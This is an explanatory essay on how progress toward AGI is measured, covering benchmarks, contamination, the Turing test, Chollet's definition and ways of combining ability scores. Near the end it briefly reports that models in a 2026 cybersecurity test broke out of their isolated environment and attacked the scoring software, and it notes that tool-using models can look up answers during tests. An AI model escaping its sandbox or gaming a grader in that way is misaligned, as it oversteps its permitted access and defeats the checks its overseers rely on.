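# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, and the role of public competitions

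## Why measuring general ability could be harder than building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Definitions differ, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. AI companies still describe their work as progress toward AGI and cite benchmark scores as evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives now recite their company's MMLU result to shareholders.

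It is much less clear how much general ability such scores reflect. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Galatzer-Levy, Morris and colleagues write that the field has "no clear framework" for measuring this. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, thought there were fairly obvious candidates for testing a finished human-level machine, but saw a recurrent difficulty in testing an unfinished one. They attributed it to "cognitive synergy", meaning that much of what the parts of a general mind can do depends on their working together. If they were right, a half-built general system might show little ability on any test.

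Some people now suggest that measuring general ability is harder than building systems that have more of it. *The Second Half*, an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, predicts that evaluation "becomes more important than training", which is a similar claim but about importance rather than difficulty. The most defensible version of the claim about difficulty is that developers have a procedure that fairly reliably produces a more capable model, but nobody has one that reliably shows how much more *generally* capable the new model is.

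### How machine learning tests a model

Suppose a developer wants a program that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. She collects photographs labelled by breed, sets some aside, and trains the program on the rest. Then she tests it on the ones she set aside. A program that had merely memorised its training photographs would do well on those and badly on the held-out ones, so she should trust the held-out score. Researchers call this separation the train-test split, and *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, a post by Yarin Gal of Oxford, calls it perhaps the most important rule in machine learning.

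The rule relies on both portions being drawn at random from the same pool, or, in technical terms, from the same distribution. If the program gets 90% of 10,000 held-out photographs right, the standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), which is 0.3 percentage points. The developer can therefore expect close to 90% on further photographs from the same source. The calculation does not cover photographs from a different source, let alone X-rays or contract law.

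The train-test split has worked better in practice than theory promised. Textbooks warned that developers who repeatedly consulted the same test set would end up fitting their models to it. *train test split* (2025), a page of notes on the method, describes how Ben Recht and colleagues checked this by building a new image set with the same process as a widely used one and running years of published models on it. The old test set proved surprisingly good at comparing models. According to Hardt, the order of the models carries over from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. That is awkward for anyone interested in AGI, because a ranking shows which of two models is better but not by how much.

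The method is even harder to apply to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn from enormous collections of internet text and an outsider cannot know what a model saw before the test. Leakage occurs when a system gets information about the test that it should not have. Contamination is a form of leakage in which the test's questions or answers were in the training data. Even without leakage, one model may have practised more than another on tasks of the same type. Hardt compares this to an exam that a weaker student passes by cramming, and suggests giving every model the same practice material before scoring it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a version that needs no answer key, in which each model first practises on the test questions without their solutions. When models practised on a random half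 of a test, their scores on the two halves were almost identical, so the practice had not just fitted them to particular questions.

Equal practice helps when testing a known task, but it defeats the purpose when testing general ability. People credit someone with general ability when she copes with unfamiliar work, so the test has to use tasks that are new to the system. A held-out question from a familiar exam doesn't meet this requirement because the task is the same. Testers also can't draw a random sample from "all tasks", because no such pool exists, and a puzzle that is new to one model may be familiar to its successor.

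A high benchmark score supports a claim about general ability only if someone has shown that the score predicts that ability. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that nobody has adequately done so, an objection that applies however good the models are. The paper also claims that language models rely on statistical shortcuts and lack robust reasoning, but this claim has held up less well. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that in a year and a half, models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions.

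### Three meanings of "harder"

Training has a number to aim at. In the first and largest stage, a language model reads a text and at each point assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, a word or a fragment of one). The next-word prediction loss scores those guesses:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and *N* is the number of words. A word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss *L*. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to grade the predictions by hand. The loss also falls predictably as developers increase data, parameters and computing power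 together. A computer can also calculate the other scores used in later stages of training, such as whether a program runs or the answer to a math problem is correct.

General ability has no counterpart to the loss *L*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a formula that converts *L* into breadth or adaptability. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues propose splitting general intelligence into ten mental faculties and testing each. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, lists the five with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition. Even with ten good tests, the results would still have to be combined. Hardt likens a many-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters. As in elections, there is no perfect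 way to count the votes, and the more varied the tasks, the more the result depends on irrelevant details. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the models at the top.

Neither developers nor testers have a formula for general ability, but only testers need to define it to succeed. Developers train models to lower the loss, and wider ability has tended to come with it.

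Measuring general ability could also be harder than building it because tests become less reliable as developers use them. Goodhart's law, in its usual wording, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and benchmarks are constantly used as targets. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers train language models, explains that they choose their data, their settings and even the version to release by benchmark numbers. Manheim concludes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a test that helped to build a model cannot then serve as proof of what the model can do. The model does not degrade in the same way, because taking a test leaves its parameters unchanged.

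A benchmark's wear often ends in saturation, when the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long but is now saturated. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, describes a "crisis in benchmarking" and says that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. They may also just have better models, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is true. Cisco wrote a new internal test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

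Some tests stay useful much longer than others. ImageNet, the picture-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, lasted nearly a decade despite fierce competition. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can speed up the writing of new benchmarks. Even so, test-makers have to keep replacing their benchmarks, whereas developers keep the models they build.

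Measuring general ability could also be harder because it takes more of people's time. Epoch AI describes the old formula for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, on which human experts could outperform the model within several hours. Epoch considers that formula obsolete and suggests dropping at least one of its requirements, which would take more time and money per benchmark. Longer tasks need experts to devise them, attempt them for comparison and often judge the results. They also need a harness, the software that shows the model the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. In *Why Evals are Hard*, Pesce expects the cost of evaluating a model to approach the cost of deploying it as tasks get longer.

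Having another AI model mark the answers saves only a limited amount of human work. Hardt points out that such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias with a small number of human-marked answers, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can only halve the number of human judgments needed, so a tester who would otherwise need 1,000 would still need at least 500.

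Measuring ability is difficult for expert work but less so elsewhere. At a staff offsite, the Epoch team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, then asked AI systems at which step in the manual each part first appears. In May 2026 the top models scored around 40%, while people seemed to finish the task in well under half an hour. Epoch thinks one person can still make a useful visual benchmark like this in about a week. It has also collected unsolved mathematical problems, which are hard to devise but easy to mark because a computer can check the solutions.

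Building general ability does take far more money and computing power than measuring it. gentic.news' *The Billion-Dollar Blind Spot* (2026) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as contrasting billions of dollars for training with thousands for independent benchmarking. His line is a quip, and "thousands" is too low, since Google alone offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five neglected faculties, but the gap is still very large.

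It also suggests that measurement may lag because few people have paid for it. More money would buy expert hours and fresh questions, which would ease the shortage of human time and some of the wear on tests. But money seems unlikely to produce an agreed objective for generality, so the lack of one is the strongest reason to think that measuring general ability could be harder than building it.

### The Turing test and the Loebner Prize

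In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing behaviour instead of defining intelligence. In his imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing also predicted that by 2000 the average judge would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not part of the test's criterion.

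Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, turned the Turing test into an annual public contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. Shieber (1994) gives a referee's account in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten judges, picked for having no special knowledge of computer science, exchanged typed messages with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers knew that no program would pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile".

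Joseph Weintraub entered a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns swapped and produced one non sequitur after another. Because nonsense was its declared topic, no reply could count against it. Five of the ten judges thought it was human. Three mistook a woman who knew Shakespeare well for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) announced that computers had "made history".

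Weintraub won again the next year by the same method. Shieber compared the contest to a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and since nobody can invent the wing in a year, the next winner has bigger springs. He contrasted this with the Kremer prize, set up in 1959 and first awarded in 1977, when a team flew a human-powered aircraft around a fixed figure-eight course. Loebner's rules required a winner every year, however poor the field. Salon reported in 2003 that academic researchers were loudly boycotting the event. It ran until 2019 without anyone winning the $100,000 grand prize, and according to the OECD's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, the entrants arguably showed no important progress in AI.

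Modern language models do far better on the Turing test, but their scores are still hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline, 21% of the time and ELIZA, a 1965 program that works by spotting keywords, 23% of the time, although any sensible ranking of general ability would put GPT-4o above ELIZA.

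Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that models passed earlier tests because the time limits were shorter. The choice of model may matter as much as the time limit, since Temtsin tested the older GPT-4. According to *Who are you?*, GPT-4 passed in at most 49.7% of games in earlier work by Jones and Bergen, compared with 66% for human participants.

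## From the idea of general intelligence to a set of tests

Before researchers can score an AI system for general intelligence, they have to define the term, divide general intelligence into abilities, choose tasks for each ability, choose people to compare the system with, and decide how to combine the results. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and their choices can change the score substantially. For example, GPT-5's published score falls by more than half if only the method of combining the results changes.

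### Choosing a definition

Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell et al.) credits Mark Gubrud with the first use of the term AGI, in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, where it meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve new ones. The book's definition puts more weight on learning than Gubrud's, which is mostly about replacing human work.

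Newer definitions differ just as much. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system to show all the cognitive abilities that people have. His test, as reported in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Almost no human would pass that test, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a lower bar in *A Definition of AGI*. They require mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They contrast this with a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

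Because so many definitions are in use, people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the view of the ARC Prize Foundation, on whose newest benchmark Astra had come close to the maximum score in one of two test set-ups. The foundation said that even saturating its benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

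### Chollet's definition: learning efficiently

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' knowledge or from a vast number of practice games. Chollet writes that developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can "buy" any level of skill without making the system any better at handling unfamiliar tasks.

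He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the total. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value skill at it, then averages over all the tasks in the range.

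Chollet measures everything except skill by the length of computer programs. He starts with the shortest program that solves a task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system already contains, in effect, before it starts to learn. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing the capitals of Europe adds almost nothing to the priors of a system learning chess. *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives while learning. If a fast learner needs only the first 10 steps of a lesson and a slow learner needs 100, Chollet counts 10 steps for the fast learner and all 100 for the slow one.

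*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that a system could not get from its priors and the simplest rule that worked in training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the number −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short rule that labels a number "true" if it is above zero fits both examples. The rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true", but a longer program that stores examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the short rule had kept working, the difficulty would be zero, and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence, however well the system performed.

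Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the quick learner needs 0.3 of experience, while the slow learner needs 1.1 because it has to see the same information repeatedly. If we leave out skill, which is equal, the quick learner gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the slow one gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

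Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for a task, and outsiders rarely know what a language model saw in training. Chollet's practical answer is to control prior knowledge through the design of the test, using only tasks that rely on what people know from birth. He takes his list from developmental psychology, which calls this *core knowledge*:

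- Objects hold together, persist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The tests cannot include words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what they mean. Chollet followed these rules when he built the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzles and games.

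The rules limit what a test-taker needs to know, but not the knowledge a developer can build into a system. Chollet says that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A language model trained on much of the internet arguably has too much built-in knowledge to qualify.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word comes down to it. Chollet claims only that researchers can act on his definition, not that it is the one true definition. The choice of definition still matters, because a system with great expertise but a poor ability to learn could do well under Gubrud's definition and badly under Chollet's.

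### Dividing intelligence into abilities

Hendrycks, Burnell and their respective colleagues start from human psychology instead. For over a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and grouped the tests whose scores correlate. The main product of this work is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers debated general intelligence largely without reference to this literature.

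Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience more widely. Eight of the faculties on their list are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a wrong impulse

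The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties. The DeepMind researchers hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

Both lists have ten entries, but they differ substantially. Mathematics and literacy make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but neither is a separate faculty on DeepMind's list. DeepMind lists attention and metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not test separately. Speed makes up 10% of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. DeepMind leaves speed off its list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it for every faculty.

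How a list divides abilities also affects its scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the Hendrycks list with 16 broad human abilities catalogued by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities such as touch and movement. They also split McGrew's "long-term storage and retrieval" in two and gave each half the same weight as mathematics. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept the two together and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57%.

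### Choosing the tasks

Once researchers have a list of abilities, they need tasks that test them. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A set of school word problems has low construct validity as a test of mathematical reasoning if systems can solve them by relying on familiar phrasing but can't reason through other mathematics.

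*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. Of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened these and narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

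The experts found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some did in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

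These percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out AI companies' private tests. Readers can't tell whether a benchmark without evidence of construct validity is a good one.

Convenient questions can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. Selecting questions for difficulty also affects scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, tested every question on leading models and excluded any that a model answered correctly. The University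 of Sydney (2026) reports that the strongest of the early models then scored only 8%, a figure that reflects the selection as well as the models' knowledge.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind ask for tasks that isolate one faculty, come in several formats, and range from easy to very hard for people. They also want testers to keep the tasks private and have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. These requirements are sensible, but isolating one faculty is hard. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, and tests searching if it can use the internet. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use, and they would give the human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that a model will then seem to become more intelligent when it gets better software.

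Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about tools covering up a weakness. Developers can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it a very long text each time, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Their definition describes each task and gives examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but they accept that two graders can give the same model different scores.

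### Choosing the people

DeepMind's protocol has three stages: test the system on tasks for every faculty, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and place the system within the range of human results. For the second stage, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They want the sample to capture the range of human ability, but also want people whose education has had time to develop the skills that real work requires.

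The sample matters because the third stage uses percentiles. A system at the 60th percentile for a given faculty did better in it than 60% of the people tested. If the researchers replaced their sample with university graduates, the same answers could put the system at the 40th percentile.

Percentiles on ten separate faculties also set a stricter standard than they appear to. One of DeepMind's example profiles shows a system above the human median on all ten. At most half of the sample could match that, since half fall below the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would match it (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but a person above the median on all ten would still be unusually well-rounded.

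The well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is unusual too. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not simply someone with a college degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. DeepMind complains that earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with real people. Its own paper doesn't provide them yet, because it profiles only hypothetical systems.

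### Combining the results

Hendrycks and colleagues do publish scores for real models. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
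| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability further. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consist of four for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. Planning is therefore worth one point in a hundred, the same as recognising letters in words. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable.

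The scores are now dated. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The zero for long-term memory storage describes GPT-5 as tested in 2025 and may not hold for newer systems.

Researchers often call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged": full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A jagged profile makes the method of combining scores matter a great deal. Take a system that scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and a steadier one that scores 60 on each. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, puts the jagged system ahead by 63.3 to 60. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root:

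$$\sqrt[3]{90 \times 90 \times 10} \approx 43.3 \qquad \sqrt[3]{60 \times 60 \times 60} = 60$$

Now the steady system is well ahead.

Which mean is right depends on how people use the system. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of success at a job that needs only that ability. If there are equal numbers of jobs for each ability, the jagged system completes more of them. But if every job has three parts that each need a different ability, and the chances are independent, the jagged system completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8% of jobs, while the steady one completes about 22%. Much real work combines abilities in this way, which is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic mean as a measure of generality.

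Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this reasoning to the Hendrycks scores. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* stands for the score on each ability and *n* for the number of abilities. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and lower values penalise weak abilities more heavily. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

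The exact figures are not very reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a minimum of 1% would have given about 39% on the scores in the table. Fourati also points out that his 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which its strongest version scored about 18%. But the two scales are unrelated, so there is no particular reason to expect their percentages to agree.

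The ranking of the two models is much more certain than the size of the gap between them. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no sensible way of combining the scores could put GPT-4 ahead. Rankings this clear are probably rare between rival models of the same generation, because each may lead on some abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their total while having no long-term memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Burnell and colleagues go further and propose no overall total, which avoids arbitrary weights across faculties. But a profile alone is not enough to determine which of two systems is more generally capable if one is better at planning and the other at learning. Burnell and colleagues also still need a way to combine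 the tasks within each faculty, and mention simple averages and statistical models that account for each task's difficulty.

### Do human categories fit machines?

All of this assumes that categories drawn from human psychology make sense for AI systems, which there are good reasons to doubt. Psychologists found the broad abilities by studying how people differ from one another, and people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others. Fourati cites evidence that a limited working memory can hold back a person's reasoning. These abilities may not be connected in the same way in machines. GPT-5 got perfect marks in mathematics but showed no capacity to store new memories, a combination that would be very rare in a person.

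Some machine abilities also have no close human counterpart. A language model receives text directly, rather than by sight, hearing or touch as people do. AI systems can also sense distance with lasers and generate images. Burnell and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines.

They reply that the framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that can't learn from instruction has a gap in its abilities, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Chollet defends a human standard on different grounds. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore rejects proposals to put all possible minds on one universal scale. If AGI means human-like breadth,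 as it does for Hassabis and Hendrycks and colleagues, a list of human abilities is a reasonable list of requirements.

The reply is more convincing when a system fails a test than when it passes. If a system can't plan, it lacks something people have, regardless of where the category came from. Passing a planning test is weaker evidence that a system can plan a long project, because the evidence linking such tests to wider ability comes from people. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance in AI systems. To find out, researchers would have to give many models both the short tests and the long projects, and check whether test scores predict success on the projects.

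## How test questions reach the model before the test

A benchmark's questions can get into a model's training data by several routes, and keeping the test secret doesn't block all of them. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five types of contamination and argue that a private test prevents only the first, in which the questions themselves enter the training data.

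### Copies, rewordings and look-alikes

Copying is the simplest route. Someone publishes a benchmark, other people repost its questions on websites and in code repositories, and a developer collects those pages for training. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets from Kaggle. Kaggle is a competition platform owned by Google, and its current and former staff wrote the paper. They also point out that training datasets include material from other datasets. The widely used Nectar dataset takes its prompts from at least six other collections, so a developer who adds it may not know everything it includes.

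Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data for test questions, but they can check Olmo 3's because its developers publish it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched that data for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team was reporting ZebraLogic scores and had filtered its data to remove test questions, yet these remained. It has since fixed the error. The finding doesn't show that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models, since outsiders can't run the same search on closed ones.

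Rewordings are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contains one that does this by a different method.

Researchers searched for duplicates of test questions in about 260 gigabytes of training text by converting the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. They took the closest matches to each question and asked a language model whether each match was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

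Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched only 1% of the data from the first stage of training and the judge missed some real duplicates. But the figures also depend on the judge rarely flagging unrelated examples as duplicates. A judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of unrelated examples would find a "duplicate" among 100 candidates for 63% of questions that had none (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs to reduce this problem.

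Training on a semantic duplicate of a test question is not obviously unfair. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who has done it before has learned something useful. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the MBPP questions, its score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like real learning.

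MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Training a model on duplicates of half of the benchmark's questions raised accuracy from 66% to about 86% on both halves, but accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed around 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at similar tasks. The comparison is weak, though, because random guessing on the detective puzzles would score about 24%, and a test that hard might not show a modest improvement.

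The researchers also tried to estimate the effect of a realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they calculated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 clean training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on the clean set, on other MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the mixture. This rate may be too high to represent most benchmarks, since MBPP's exercises are unusually common and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions.

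A developer can also prepare a model for test questions that haven't leaked. The published examples show what the hidden questions will be like, and a program or a language model can produce thousands more of the same kind. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on such synthetic data. This is ordinary preparation for a contest, but the resulting score partly reflects practice at one type of puzzle.

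To check for this, Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose, before scoring, changes that should make no difference, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant sentence. Testers then report the scores on both the original and the changed questions. A much lower score on the changed questions is evidence that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

A model may also have seen the facts behind a question during training, even if it never saw the question itself. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports, which may be in the model's training data. A model can also "predict" an event correctly because its training data includes news of the outcome.

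### Leaks during testing

Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked from that moment. Many companies offer settings that stop them from storing the questions, but the tester has to trust the company to follow its policy and every colleague to use the right settings. Treating the test as leaked is cautious, since the company may never train on the questions.

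To limit leakage, ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. One is a "semi-private" set used for intermediate scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this set carries some risk of leakage because commercial services have received it. The other set is kept fully private for the contest's final scores.

Models that can use tools may also find the answers while taking the test. In a programming test, the project's saved history may contain the correction that the model is supposed to write. A model with internet access may find the benchmark and its answers online. Cutting off the internet helps but isn't completely reliable. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key,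 but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring software.

This kind of leakage depends on what a model does in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that it won't happen. Each tester has to check the records of their own run.

### Clues in the files

Some leaks come from file metadata rather than from the questions themselves. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest run with the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, in which entrants had to detect simulated alien signals that the organisers had added to real radio telescope recordings. The organisers processed the recordings with signals separately from those without and didn't reset the files' timestamps, so entrants could use the timestamps to tell which recordings contained a signal.

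The same contest had a second, subtler leak. The organisers had matched the average and spread of the added signals to the background, but their code stored the added signals as 16-bit numbers and the background as 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number is rounded more coarsely, so 0.1 is stored as about 0.09998 instead of about 0.100000001. These tiny differences were enough to separate the two classes.

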